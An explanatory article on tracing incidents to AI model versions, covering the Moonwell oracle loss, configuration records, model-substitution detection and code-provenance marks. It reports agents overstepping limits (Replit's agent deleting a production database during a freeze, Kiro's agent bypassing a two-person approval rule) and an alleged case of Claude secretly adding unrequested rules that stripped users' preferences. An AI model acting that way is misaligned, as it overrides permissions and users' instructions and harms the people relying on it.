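# Tracing an Incident to a Specific Model Version in Systems Built by Humans and AI Agents

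## What tracing an incident to a model version involves

When software fails or an automated action does harm, tracing the incident to a model version means working out which exact version of which AI model produced the faulty part, what instructions and settings it ran under, and whether a different choice would have made the harm less likely. The problem arises in co-authored systems, which are working systems with parts made by both people and AI agents. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can edit files or run commands as well as answer questions.

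Software teams have long kept a history of who changed what, a practice that developed around human authors. A person's name on a change is more useful to an investigator than a model's name, because a colleague can still ask the person months later what they had in mind. A model has no memory of the work unless someone saved a record of it.

### The Moonwell loss of February 2026

Moonwell is a cryptocurrency lending service that runs on automated contracts. Users deposit one token as collateral and borrow another. If the collateral loses too much value, anyone may repay part of the loan and take collateral in exchange (a liquidation). The contracts get their prices from a component called an oracle.

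On 15 February 2026 a change to Moonwell's oracles took effect. One of the tokens, cbETH, stands for a holding of the currency ether plus accumulated rewards, and one unit trades for about 1.12 ether. Its dollar price is a product of two numbers:

price of cbETH in dollars = (ether per cbETH) × (dollars per ether)

The new configuration left out the second number. The oracle therefore reported about $1.12 for a token worth about $2,200, according to Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*. Automated traders took 1,096 cbETH from borrowers by repaying trivial sums. Other users put up minimal collateral and borrowed cbETH at the false price. Moonwell's risk manager cut the borrowing limit within four minutes, according to Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous article of 21 February 2026. But liquidations continued because a correction to the oracle had to pass a vote and a waiting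 period that together took five days. Moonwell ended up with $1.78 million of bad debt (loans with no collateral left to cover them). Borrowers also had net losses of about $2.68 million across roughly 181 accounts, according to The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell sets out $2.68M cbETH liquidation compensation framework* (2026).

The faulty change had come in through a pull request, the normal route for shared code. A pull request is a proposal to add one or more commits, which are sets of changes saved in a version-control system such as Git. Others can review the commits before the project accepts them. A Moonwell contributor with the username anajuliabit submitted pull request 578, and one of its commit messages included the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 4.6", which names a model from the company Anthropic. A structured line like this at the end of a commit message is called a trailer, and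 its format varies from tool to tool.

Two days after the loss, a smart-contract auditor who goes by Pashov wrote in a post, which ForkLog reproduced, that "Claude Opus 4.6 wrote vulnerable code". The claim then entered the public record through the OECD's incident monitor. According to the machine-generated summary in the monitor's entry, *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell*, the model "co-authored faulty code", though the entry also leaves open the possibility that a human developer introduced the flaw.

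The trailer supports only the claim that the model took part in that commit. It doesn't show which lines the person wrote and which the model wrote. Rekt lists what it takes to be Claude's contributions: a fix to how the code validates a type of number, an error handler that avoids deploying the same oracle twice, the removal of an unused import, and a test that a reported price is above zero, which a price of $1.12 would pass. The cbETH price feed is not on the list, so the list doesn't support Rekt's conclusion that the AI made the error. To make even this list, Rekt had to assume that the model wrote everything in the commit that bore its name.

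The request is also missing, and the same trailer would fit whether someone asked the model to write the price configuration from scratch or to tidy code that a person had already written. The evidence about review comes from Rekt, which reports that GitHub's Copilot, an AI review tool, left four comments on the four changed files, that human reviewers passed the change, and that 99.1% of the governance vote favoured it. Rekt does not name the human reviewers or report whether any of them worked through the cbETH formula.

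### Authorship and cause

The Moonwell argument conflates authorship attribution with causal attribution. Authorship attribution identifies which person or configuration produced a change or action. Causal attribution establishes whether a different model, prompt or setting would have made the failure less likely.

Let p(A) be the chance that a task ends in the failure when configuration A does the work, and p(B) the chance when configuration B does the same task. Authorship is the finding that A did the work. A causal finding against A requires p(A) to be clearly higher than p(B). If the two chances are equal, switching models would not have made the failure less likely, even if A's model wrote every faulty line.

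A model can also contribute to a failure without writing the fault. Rekt quotes Patrick Collins of the security firm Cyfrin, who argued that AI is very good at convincing people that their code is good. If so, a set of neat fixes around a human mistake might have reassured reviewers. Protos adds that observers noticed over 1,000 commits in one week on the contributor's profile, a pace that leaves little time for careful reading. The use of AI could plausibly have led to the loss in either way, but neither article has evidence that Moonwell's reviewers went wrong like this.

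Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that Pashov later softened his criticism of the model, said that even senior developers could have made the same mistake, and faulted the project's testing instead. Mikko Ohtamaa of Trading Strategy argued more fully that automated integration tests catch errors like this one, whoever wrote the code. He said Moonwell had tests, but none that checked whether a price was plausible.

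Ohtamaa also gave Claude the pull request after the fact and asked which oracle address was incorrect and why. That experiment can't settle much, because Ohtamaa had already told the model that there was an error and roughly where to look. Pashov concedes that a senior developer could make the mistake, but that doesn't show whether this model makes it more often than a senior developer or another model does. A claim that the model version caused the incident depends on that comparison.

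Moonwell's earlier history is better evidence. In November 2025 the service accepted a price of about 1.65 million ether for a single unit of wrsETH, a token designed to track the price of one ether, which left about $3.7 million of bad debt. Behnke (2025), in *Explained*, an analysis for the security firm Halborn, traced the error to the outside price supplier and faulted Moonwell for having no guardrail against unrealistic values. In February the bad price came from Moonwell's own configuration, which left out a multiplication. In both cases the contracts acted on an absurd price because no check stopped them. The choice of model in February cannot explain the missing check, which had already cost the protocol millions three months earlier. It might still explain why someone left out the multiplication, but there is almost no public evidence on that question.

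### What a model's name leaves out

Suppose the trailer had been accurate line by line. "Claude Opus 4.6" would still name only one of the things that shaped the work.

A model version is one fixed release of a model. Providers give each release an exact identifier, the model ID, and may also offer an alias, a name they can redirect to a newer version. The prompt is the text the model receives. It includes the user's request and usually a longer set of standing instructions, the system prompt, which the user may never see. Much of this text comes from the harness, the software around the model, such as Claude Code or Cursor, that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. The configuration consists of the model version, prompt and harness, along with the settings and the servers that run the model.

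A case from spring 2026 shows why the rest of the configuration matters. Users had complained for weeks that Claude's answers were getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the complaints to three changes: a new default level of reasoning effort, a caching optimisation that dropped the model's earlier reasoning, and a system prompt edit meant to shorten answers. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, which developers use to call the models directly. A team that logged only the model's name during those weeks would have had no record of the changes.

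Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude, in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, that the same model on the same task can fail differently under different configurations. They sorted 695 public incidents into 12 kinds of failure and found every kind both where a user took part in each step and where the agent worked largely alone. The form of the failure differed, as did whether anyone could see it, stop it or undo it. Because they read incident reports and did not run controlled comparisons, their study provides stronger evidence about what users could do about a failure than about how likely each configuration was to fail.

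*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) points out that even the same version of a model is not guaranteed to produce identical output. The comparison above is therefore between probabilities, and a single rerun proves little.

A dispute in November 2026 was much more about cause than authorship. Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the matchmaking company Keeper, said that Claude had secretly added rules to Keeper's code that ignored members' skin-tone preferences. *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences* (Faisal, 2026) gives the details, all of which are Kozloski's claims. An audit with Google's Gemini 4 Neon model found the edits. In a test he shared, a member who had marked light skin and blue eyes as very important lost the whole entry, including eye colour. Keeper estimated that the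 rules affected about 6.5% of members with written preferences about looks.

Kozloski called part of this intentional sabotage. Anthropic's spokesperson, Edwin Wee Arbus, disputed that explanation for complaints of this sort, saying that some reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it made for itself during a long task. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) says users were suspicious because Anthropic had released its Fable 5 model in June with safeguards that deliberately and invisibly weakened its help with some AI development work. Anthropic had then apologised.

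So the incident has at least three possible causes, and each would leave different evidence. A rule that the agent made for itself should appear in the record of that piece of work, if Keeper saved one. A tendency from training should show up when someone gives the same task to several model versions. An intervention on the provider's servers might leave no trace in the customer's records. Pearl's article identifies the model only as "Claude", without a version, which isn't enough to start testing for a tendency from training.

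### Faulty code and harmful actions

At Moonwell and Keeper, the harm came from code that ran after the agent had finished, but an agent can also do harm directly, while it acts. Wang and colleagues describe two cases from 2025. A coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on all changes. Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve production changes, and took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly thirteen hours.

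The evidence an investigator is missing depends on whether the incident came from faulty code or an agent's direct action. With faulty code, version control preserves the exact text that failed, and often the names of those who approved it. But weeks may pass between the writing and the failure, several people may have edited the same lines, and the record of the agent's work may be gone. A direct action may leave no commit, so investigators rely on the session log, which records an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls during one piece of work, and on the logs of whatever system the agent touched. These logs can mislead because an agent that works with an engineer's access may appear under the engineer's name. Permissions also matter more with direct actions, since what Kiro's agent was able to reach contributed as much to the outage as anything the model wrote.

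### Why anyone needs to know

How much detail an investigation needs depends on its purpose.

A team that wants to learn from a failure needs to study one case in depth, including what information the agent had, what someone asked for, and what the reviewers checked. The exact model version may matter little. Moonwell, for example, needed a plausibility test on prices whichever model its contributors used.

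Detecting a pattern of misbehaviour in a particular version takes less detail about each case but many more cases. Every record must include the same few fields in comparable form, above all the model ID and the harness version. The count of failures must also be divided by exposure, the amount of work the version did, or the most popular model will usually look like the worst. Public records are poorly suited to this. Wang and colleagues found that incident reports rarely describe approval requirements or the scope of an agent's actions consistently, so they used two broad bands of autonomy. Anyone who counted failures by model from entries like the OECD's on Moonwell would also attribute one to Claude Opus 4.6 on the basis of a trailer.

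Establishing liability requires another set of facts, chiefly who requested the work, who approved it, who put it into use and how much each injured party lost, supported by records that nobody could have altered since. Liability then depends on how the law applies to those facts. Some of them don't depend on whether AI was involved. For its compensation plan, Moonwell calculated each borrower's loss as the collateral lost minus the debt that the liquidation had repaid, according to The Cryptonomist, and that amount is the same whoever wrote the oracle configuration.

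### From failure to cause

A full investigation connects the failure, the change or action that produced it, the session in which that occurred, the configuration in use during the session, and the cause. The published accounts of Moonwell cover some of these better than others.

| Link | What the investigator must establish | Moonwell, from published accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure | What went wrong, when, and with what damage | cbETH priced at about $1.12 from 15 February 2026; $1.78 million of bad debt |
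| Change or action | Which edit or act produced the failure | An oracle configuration without the dollars-per-ether factor, in pull request 578 (Protos) |
| Session | In which piece of work someone or something made the change | No session log in Rekt or Protos |
| Configuration | Model ID, harness version, prompts, settings, tools | A model name in a trailer |
| Cause | Whether another configuration would have made the failure less likely | In dispute, with no comparison of models on the original task |

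Pashov's first post went straight from the change to the cause. Checking the session in between would have slowed him down, and a session is hard to reconstruct from memory. *Who Asked for This?* (2026), a paper on writing with AI agents, cites research in which people later misremembered whether text and ideas had come from them or from the AI. Their accuracy fell most where the two had worked together. The paper also argues that a plain "human" or "AI" label cannot explain how successive rounds of revision shaped a passage. An investigator therefore needs a provenance record, which stores who or what produced a change, with which configuration and at whose request. Without one, the investigator has to guess which configuration to rerun when testing for cause.

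## Recording which model, prompt and settings were used

An agent's configuration has several layers. The lowest is the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. The provider's servers load the weights, turn the model's probabilities into text and may screen requests for safety. The harness adds the system prompt, the tools, the project's instruction files, a setting for reasoning effort and some of the earlier conversation. Providers and harness developers change these layers often, usually without changing the model's name. Sometimes even the weights change under the same name. The state of most layers at a given moment is hard to recover afterwards.

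### Model IDs and aliases

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the weights behind a model ID never change and that any update ships under a new ID. The promise doesn't cover aliases such as `claude-sonnet-4-5`, which points to the newest dated release of Sonnet 4.5. Before the Claude 4.6 generation, a full model ID ended in a date, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. Anthropic then dropped the dates, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a full ID that identifies one fixed set of weights, even though it looks like the older alias.

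The same model also has different IDs on different clouds. Claude Haiku 4.5 is `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001` on Anthropic's API and `claude-haiku-4-5@20251001` on Google Cloud, while Amazon's Bedrock service adds a prefix and a suffix. A count of failures by ID would split one model into several unless someone matched the IDs first.

Claude Code has further aliases, listed in Anthropic's *Model configuration*. `opus` selects Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's API but Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's cloud service for AI models. The model an alias selects can also change partway through a piece of work. A developer whose setting is `haiku` may start a session on Haiku 4.5 and resume it on Haiku 5.5.

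Claude Code can replace an exact model ID in a settings file with an alias. For users who connect directly to Anthropic's API, v2.1.257 and later versions change a saved model value of `claude-fable-5` to `fable`, which normally points to Fable 5.1, and display a notice once. The settings an investigator finds after an incident may therefore differ from those in use at the time.

OpenAI also mixes exact names with aliases. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, it released three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, on 9 July 2026, and the alias `gpt-5.6` routes requests to Sol. A developer who writes "GPT-5.6" by hand in a commit message could mean any of the three. OpenAI sometimes updates a model without changing its name. On 28 May 2026 it announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API, so a record of that model needs a date as well as the name.

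Google's auto-updated aliases always point to the latest stable Gemini model, according to Google Cloud's *model versions*. Tech Dev Notes (2026), which reproduces Google's developer changelog, records that `gemini-flash-latest` began to point to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026. A team that had logged only the alias could tell whether a failure came before or after the switch, unless it happened on that day.

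The record should hold both the alias and the ID it resolved to. The ID identifies the weights, and the alias explains how the model could change without any action by the team. But an exact ID doesn't guarantee a later replay, because providers retire old models. A user's reply in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for `gpt-5-2025-08-07`.

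### The servers behind a fixed ID

Anthropic warns that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the model ID and weights stay the same. Sampling logic picks each token, a word or piece of a word, from the probabilities the model assigns. Anthropic describes the differences these changes cause as occasional and minor, and says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause if a model starts to behave differently under the same ID.

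Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, measured how much serving software can change a model's results. They ran five open-weight models on six serving programs, keeping the weights, prompts and hardware the same and setting each model to always take the most probable token. In the worst case, a small DeepSeek reasoning model solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems on the reference software and 61.9% on Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Three of the five models varied by less than half a percentage point on the same problems, so the effect depends heavily on the pairing of model and software.

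Comparing average scores also misses part of the change. For the DeepSeek model, Ollama and the reference software gave different answers to 27% of the questions, though their scores differed by only 16.6 points. An incident usually involves one particular output, so the rate of disagreement matters more. Pape and colleagues traced the differences to caching, low-level code for the graphics chips, and default settings that vary between programs. A team that hosts its own model can record the program and its version, but a customer of a commercial API usually can't see either.

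Anthropic's customers were in that position in August and September 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three overlapping faults in the company's servers. A routing error sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. A misconfiguration on another group of servers sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A compiler bug could make the sampling code drop the most probable token.

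The weights were correct throughout, and so was the model ID in every customer's logs. Routing was also "sticky", so a user whose first request went to the wrong kind of server was likely to be sent there again, while a colleague with identical settings noticed nothing. A customer could usefully have kept the exact time of each request and the provider's identifier for it, because Anthropic could use them to look up which server had answered.

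### Prompts, effort and context

Reasoning effort, a harness setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers or acts, is easy to misread. Claude Code sets it to `medium` by default on Opus 5.5, `high` on Opus 5 and `xhigh` on Opus 4.7. Anthropic calibrates the scale separately for each model, so `medium` on one is not the same amount of reasoning as `medium` on another. The level applied can also differ from the one the user asked for. Opus 4.6 has no `xhigh`, so Claude Code runs it at `high` instead, and an organisation can cap the level for its members. It is therefore more useful to record the level the harness sent with the request than the level the user chose.

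Project instruction files hold a team's standing rules for the agent, such as which tests to run. Claude Code reads them from a file called CLAUDE.md. Teams often keep these files in version control, where the commit identifies the text. Context handling, which is what the harness keeps, shortens or discards from the conversation so far, is less visible. Two sessions with the same prompt and settings can differ because one has lost its earlier reasoning.

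The three changes behind the spring 2026 complaints about Claude all fell within seven weeks. In its April postmortem, Anthropic gave these dates:

| Change in Claude Code | In effect, 2026 | Models | What would have exposed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Effort level sent with each request |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn after an hour's idleness | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Harness version, or a copy of the outgoing requests |
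| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Text of the system prompt |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort because long waits sometimes made the program look frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster. The company announced the change in the product, but most users stayed on the new default, and some complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent.

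The deletion of earlier reasoning was a bug. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, Claude Code set the API to keep only the most recent block of reasoning on every later turn. Claude kept editing files and calling tools with less and less record of why, and users saw it repeat itself, forget things and make odd tool choices.

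The instruction to be brief limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing before release had shown no harm. When Anthropic later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. That figure covers only the prompt change, and Anthropic published no comparable number for the bug.

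These problems looked like one long decline because each affected a different group of users on a different schedule. A developer who used Opus 4.6 throughout would have had the same model ID, `claude-opus-4-6`, every day, even as the model's behavior changed. In mid-March the model reasoned less, unless the developer had chosen an effort level. At the end of March it also became forgetful, but only in sessions that had sat idle. Around 12 April both problems were gone, but on 17 April the answers became terse and the code somewhat worse.

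A record with only that ID would have made it look as if the model had deteriorated. A developer following Anthropic's general advice about stable IDs would then have checked the servers, which were working normally. Comparing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 in the third week of April wouldn't have helped much either, since the same instruction affected both. Anyone who also called Opus 4.6 directly through the API had a better clue, because the changes had no effect there.

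The bug also shows why recording the user's settings isn't enough. Those settings hadn't changed, and the fault was in what Claude Code sent to the API. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and Anthropic's staff took more than a week to find the cause. A customer who had recorded the harness version could at least have noticed later that the bad sessions all ran on versions before v2.1.101, which contained the fix.

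A prompt change can do far more damage than a 3% drop. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation on 14 May, bypassing the company's review process. The company began publishing Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could examine them.

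In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot. The update had been active for 16 hours and had restored old instructions, including ones to tell it like it is and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. The company said the change was independent of the underlying language model.

That is a fair account of what changed, but it doesn't rule out the model as a cause. Another model given the same instructions might have refused to praise Hitler, and xAI published no such comparison. A company that sells access to a model also has some interest in blaming the prompt. An outsider who had logged "Grok 3" or "Grok 4" for each reply couldn't have examined either explanation without the text of the prompt in use at the time.

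### The model requested and the model served

The model a user or program names in a request (the model requested) can differ from the one that generates the response (the model served), even without any deception by the provider. This can happen in several documented ways in Claude Code.

In Anthropic's harness, a user can choose up to three fallback models for when the first choice is overloaded or unavailable. The switch lasts for one turn, after which the harness tries the original model again. Another setting, `opusplan`, uses an Opus model to plan the work and a Sonnet model to write the code. Which model made an error then depends on whether the error was in the plan or in its execution.

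Safety classifiers cause a longer-lasting switch. When a classifier flags a request to Opus 5.5 as a cybersecurity matter, Claude Code by default reruns it on Opus 4.8, and the session stays on that model until the user switches back. Flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. The first request in a session can trigger the switch even if the user asks for nothing unusual, because it includes the project's instruction file and the state of its repository. Work on a security-related project may therefore run largely on Opus 4.8 while the settings show Opus 5.5. A record of the requested model could then be wrong for security code, where mistakes are likely to be serious.

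After such a switch, a session that ran at Opus 5.5's default effort of `medium` stays at `medium` on Opus 4.8, even though Opus 4.8 defaults to `high`. Rerunning the task on Opus 4.8 with default settings would therefore test a different configuration.

Claude Code displays a notice in the transcript when a safety classifier causes it to switch models in the main conversation. Programs that run Claude Code automatically often collect structured output instead, which omits some warnings about model changes. For these cases, Anthropic directs developers to a field called `modelUsage`. Because one session can involve several models, the record of each request should name the model that served it.

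### How far a user can check the provider's word

A field such as `modelUsage` is still the provider's own statement, so how much to trust it depends partly on who the provider is. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied unofficial resellers that offer cheap access to well-known models, often in countries where the official service isn't available. It found that 187 academic papers had used 17 such services, and it tested 24 endpoints (a service's connection points for particular models) from three of them. Eleven failed a test that compares a model's answers with known fingerprints. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers.

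Those results don't apply to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and Zhang and colleagues don't extend them even to the 14 resellers they didn't test. They treat a fingerprint match as supporting evidence of a model's identity, not proof. An investigator should still ask early whether a request went to the model's developer or through an intermediary. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You? (2026)* separates full replacement of a model from "dilution", in which a weaker model answers only some of the requests. It notes that either can result from misconfiguration or cost control as well as fraud.

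Simple checks of which model a service is running are unreliable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked models what they were. The models could often name their family and developer, but correctly reported details such as their size less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction could make them claim another identity. Classifiers trained to distinguish a model's text from that of a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save money, were about 50% accurate, the same as guessing. Comparing answers word for word risked false alarms, because even with random choice switched off, the outputs of commercial services never exactly matched those of a local copy over 100 questions.

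Better tests look at many responses statistically. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, start by running the claimed model on their own computer and working out how improbable it rates each token that the service returned. For every response they calculate

z = S / √V

where S is the total improbability (measured as the negative logarithm of probability) minus the amount to be expected from the claimed model, and V is the variance of that amount. A response from the claimed model should score near zero. Honest providers use different sampling settings, which shift the scores of a whole batch, so the method first finds the single temperature (a setting for how randomly a model picks tokens) that brings the batch's total closest to zero. It then counts the responses that still score above 3. Too many of them suggest that another model wrote part of the batch.

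With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time across 26 endpoints. When a substitute answered one request in ten, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It did much worse when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one setting, with long answers from Qwen3.6-27B in place of Qwen3.8-27B, the detection rate never rose above 7%. This is a serious weakness for incident work, where investigators often need to know which of two neighbouring versions ran. The test also needs the claimed model's weights, so a customer can't use it on Claude or GPT models.

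*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests which tools an agent's model picks. The method offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and repeats each of 20 situations 50 times. It then compares the pattern of choices with that of a trusted copy. It told apart all 630 pairs in a set of 36 models.

The tool test's main advantage is that it rarely mistakes a hidden system prompt for a different model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues gave five small models three different system messages without changing their weights. Two tests based on the models' text output wrongly reported a different model in 10 and 8 of the 15 cases, while the tool test did so in 1, though this is a small sample. Hidden prompts are a real problem. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, 44% of 75 endpoints reported a number of input tokens that didn't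 fit the model's official format. Logging that number is an easy way to notice text added to a request.

The tool test still needs a trusted copy for comparison. The developer's official API can serve as one when the suspect is a reseller, but nothing similar is available for checking the developer itself. The test also missed partial substitution when GPT-4o answered half the requests and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini answered the rest. Wang, Zhao and colleagues caution that a failed test doesn't prove substitution, since serving settings can also affect which tools the model chooses.

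Stronger checks need the provider's help. Some services return log probabilities, the model's figures for how likely each token was, and Cai and colleagues found these much more revealing than text. They also tested trusted execution environments, in which the hardware certifies which software and weights it is running. With 64 simultaneous requests, this protection reduced throughput by less than 3%, so getting providers to adopt it is a bigger obstacle than speed.

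*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a lighter scheme, in which an auditor teaches each model to favour a secret set of words in the reasoning summary that accompanies its answer, and later checks the summary for them. On four open models with at most 7 billion parameters, the check caught nearly all substitutions with a 1% false-alarm rate. Translating the summaries into another language and back cut detection to 79% on average. The scheme also certifies only the summary, so a provider could still have another model write the answer.

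Except for hardware attestation and, to a degree, marked summaries, these methods test a service as it is on the day of the test, usually over hundreds of requests. They can't show which model answered one request last month. A failed audit is a reason to doubt the provider's records, and a pass gives them limited support. For a past incident, the response's metadata is normally the best evidence a customer has, if somebody saved it.

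### A minimal configuration record

Suppose a developer asks an agent to change a login service and types `opus` as the model. A safety classifier then flags one of the requests. The example below describes the flagged request. It is invented, but its defaults and fallback follow Anthropic's documentation.

| Field | Example | Failure it would expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 2 December 2026, 14:07:31 UTC | A server fault or unannounced update with a known date, such as the 2025 routing error |
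| Provider and request identifier | Anthropic API, direct; `req_7Kd2` | Substitution by a reseller; a fault that only the provider can look up |
| Model requested | `opus`, resolved to `claude-opus-5-5` | An alias that moved to a new version |
| Model served | `claude-opus-4-8`, after a cybersecurity flag | A fallback that the settings file doesn't show |
| Harness | Claude Code v2.1.318 | A harness bug, such as the deleted reasoning of March 2026 |
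| System prompt | Hash `9f2c41`; full text in storage | A changed instruction, as in the April 2026 and xAI cases |
| Project instructions | CLAUDE.md at commit `4b1e07a` | A missing, outdated or harmful project rule |
| Effort applied | `medium`, kept from Opus 5.5 | A lowered default, or a replay at the wrong level |
| Context | 1-million-token window; nothing summarised or deleted | Loss of earlier instructions or reasoning |
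| Tools and permissions | File editing and shell; no production access | Missing test tools, or more access than the task required |
| Sampling and serving software | Provider defaults; software not visible | On a self-hosted model, a change of serving program or its settings |

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text, and in practice any edit to the text produces a different one. Comparing hashes is a quick way to tell whether two requests had different system prompts, but nobody can reconstruct a prompt from its hash, so the team also has to store each version of the prompt once. The developer's request and the agent's replies belong in the session log.

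Most of these values stay the same for hours, so a harness can save the full record at the start of a session and add an entry whenever a field changes, as long as it still records the time, identifier and model served for every request. Values the customer can't see should be marked as such, as in the last row, because an empty field might also mean that nobody looked.

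## Marking which code an agent wrote

An investigator can use a configuration record only if something connects it to the code that failed. Programmers make this connection with marks, which are notes about who or what produced the code, stored in it or beside it. They can add a trailer to the commit message, give the agent its own account, record which lines the agent wrote, or sign a statement about a finished file.

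Marks have to survive squashing and rebasing, which programmers use to tidy their commit history. Squashing combines several commits into one, and rebasing replays commits on top of newer work. Git identifies each commit by a hash computed from the saved files, the message and the commit before it. Squashing and rebasing both produce commits with new hashes, so a mark filed under an old hash gets lost unless a tool moves it.

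### Commit trailers

A trailer is the cheapest mark. Here an agent has helped with a change to an imaginary shop's refund code (a real trailer would usually have an email address after the name):

```
Reduce refunds over the first 30 days

Co-authored-by: Claude Opus 5.5
```

The harness usually adds the line when it makes the commit, though a person can also type it. The line applies to the whole commit, so it doesn't show which code the agent wrote and which the person wrote, which was the problem at Moonwell.

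Anyone can forge a trailer, because Git treats it as ordinary text and doesn't check that the model took part. Altering one afterwards is harder to hide, because the trailer is part of the commit message. Changing it also changes the hash of that commit and every later one, so colleagues with a copy of the old history can spot the mismatch.

A rebase normally leaves the commit message unchanged. A squash requires a new message, written by a person or the hosting service, and the co-author trailer survives only if that message includes it. A trailer that survives covers more code than before. For example, if an agent wrote one test in one of six commits and a person wrote everything else, the squashed commit lists the agent as co-author of all the changes.

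### Separate accounts for agents

A team can also give the agent an account of its own on the service that hosts the code. GitHub's Copilot coding agent works this way. It commits under Copilot's name, with the person who assigned the task as co-author. Git has separate fields for the author, who wrote the change, and the committer, who saved it in its present form:

```
Author:  refunds-agent
Commit:  H. Koster
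```

Both fields are free text that Git takes from the user's settings, so they are as easy to forge as a trailer. The account that uploaded the code is better evidence because the hosting service checks a password or key at each upload and records the check in a log the developer can't edit. An agent can also sign its commits with a key that nobody else holds, but the signature covers one exact commit and doesn't carry over to the new commit that a squash or rebase creates.

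An account identifies the agent but rarely the model, because the same `refunds-agent` might run on Opus 5.5 in the morning and on a fallback model in the afternoon. Unlike the other marks, accounts also cover actions outside the code. If an agent deletes a database, the database's log may show which account the agent used.

### Agent Trace

Trailers and accounts describe whole commits, but Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft standard for recording the origin of individual lines, in a format that any harness can read and write. Cursor published version 0.1.0 in January 2026, and the standard was still at that version in November. It does not cover legal ownership or code quality.

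| Field | Contents | Required? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `version`, `id`, `timestamp` | Version of the format, a unique identifier, the time of recording | Yes |
| `vcs` | Version-control system and the commit | No |
| `tool` | Name and version of the harness | No |
| `files` | Path of each file and the conversations that contributed to it | Yes |
| `url`, `related` | Links to the conversation, session or prompt | No |
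| `ranges` | First and last line of each stretch of code | Yes |
| `content_hash` | Hash of the text in a range, for finding it after it moves | No |
| `contributor` | Type of contributor and, optionally, the model ID | No |
| `metadata` | Anything else a vendor wants to add | No |

The contributor type is `human` for code that a developer wrote directly and `ai` for code that a model generated. `mixed` covers both AI output that a person edited and human code that an AI edited. `unknown` is for code whose origin nobody can determine.

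For an investigator, `mixed` is the least informative of these because it doesn't show who edited whose code or how much they changed. A person who fixes one comma in an agent's function and an agent that rewrites most of a person's function both produce a `mixed` record. `unknown` is at least different from an empty record, which may mean only that the developer's editor didn't support the format.

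To find the origin of a line, an investigator runs Git's `blame` command, which gives the last commit that changed the line. The investigator then looks up the trace record for that commit and file, and finds the range that contains the line. This lookup must use the line's number at that commit, since later edits may have moved the line.

The format can hold much of what an investigation needs. It allows a different model for each range, which matters when a harness switches models partway through. In one of Cursor's sample records, a single conversation produced code in two files, one with a Claude model and the other with GPT-4o. But the important fields are optional. Cursor's example of a minimal valid record has an `ai` contributor for lines 1 to 50 of a file, with no model, harness or commit, so a tool could comply with the standard without giving an investigator anything to trace.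 The format also has no standard field for reasoning effort, the system prompt, or whether the model ID refers to the model requested or the model served.

The draft's formal schema requires a two-part version number, such as 1.0, but its sample records all use 0.1.0, so a strict checker would reject them.

Agent Trace has no field for a signature, so anyone who can write to the store of records can forge a record. The content hash doesn't prevent this, and Cursor's examples use MurmurHash, a fast function for finding matching text that wasn't designed to resist deliberate tampering. Cursor also leaves implementers to decide how to store records and how to handle rebases and merges. It offers a partial solution to the latter for users of Jujutsu, an alternative to Git, because Jujutsu's change identifiers stay the same when a developer amends or rebases a commit. Git records use the commit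 hash, which changes in both cases.

### Git AI

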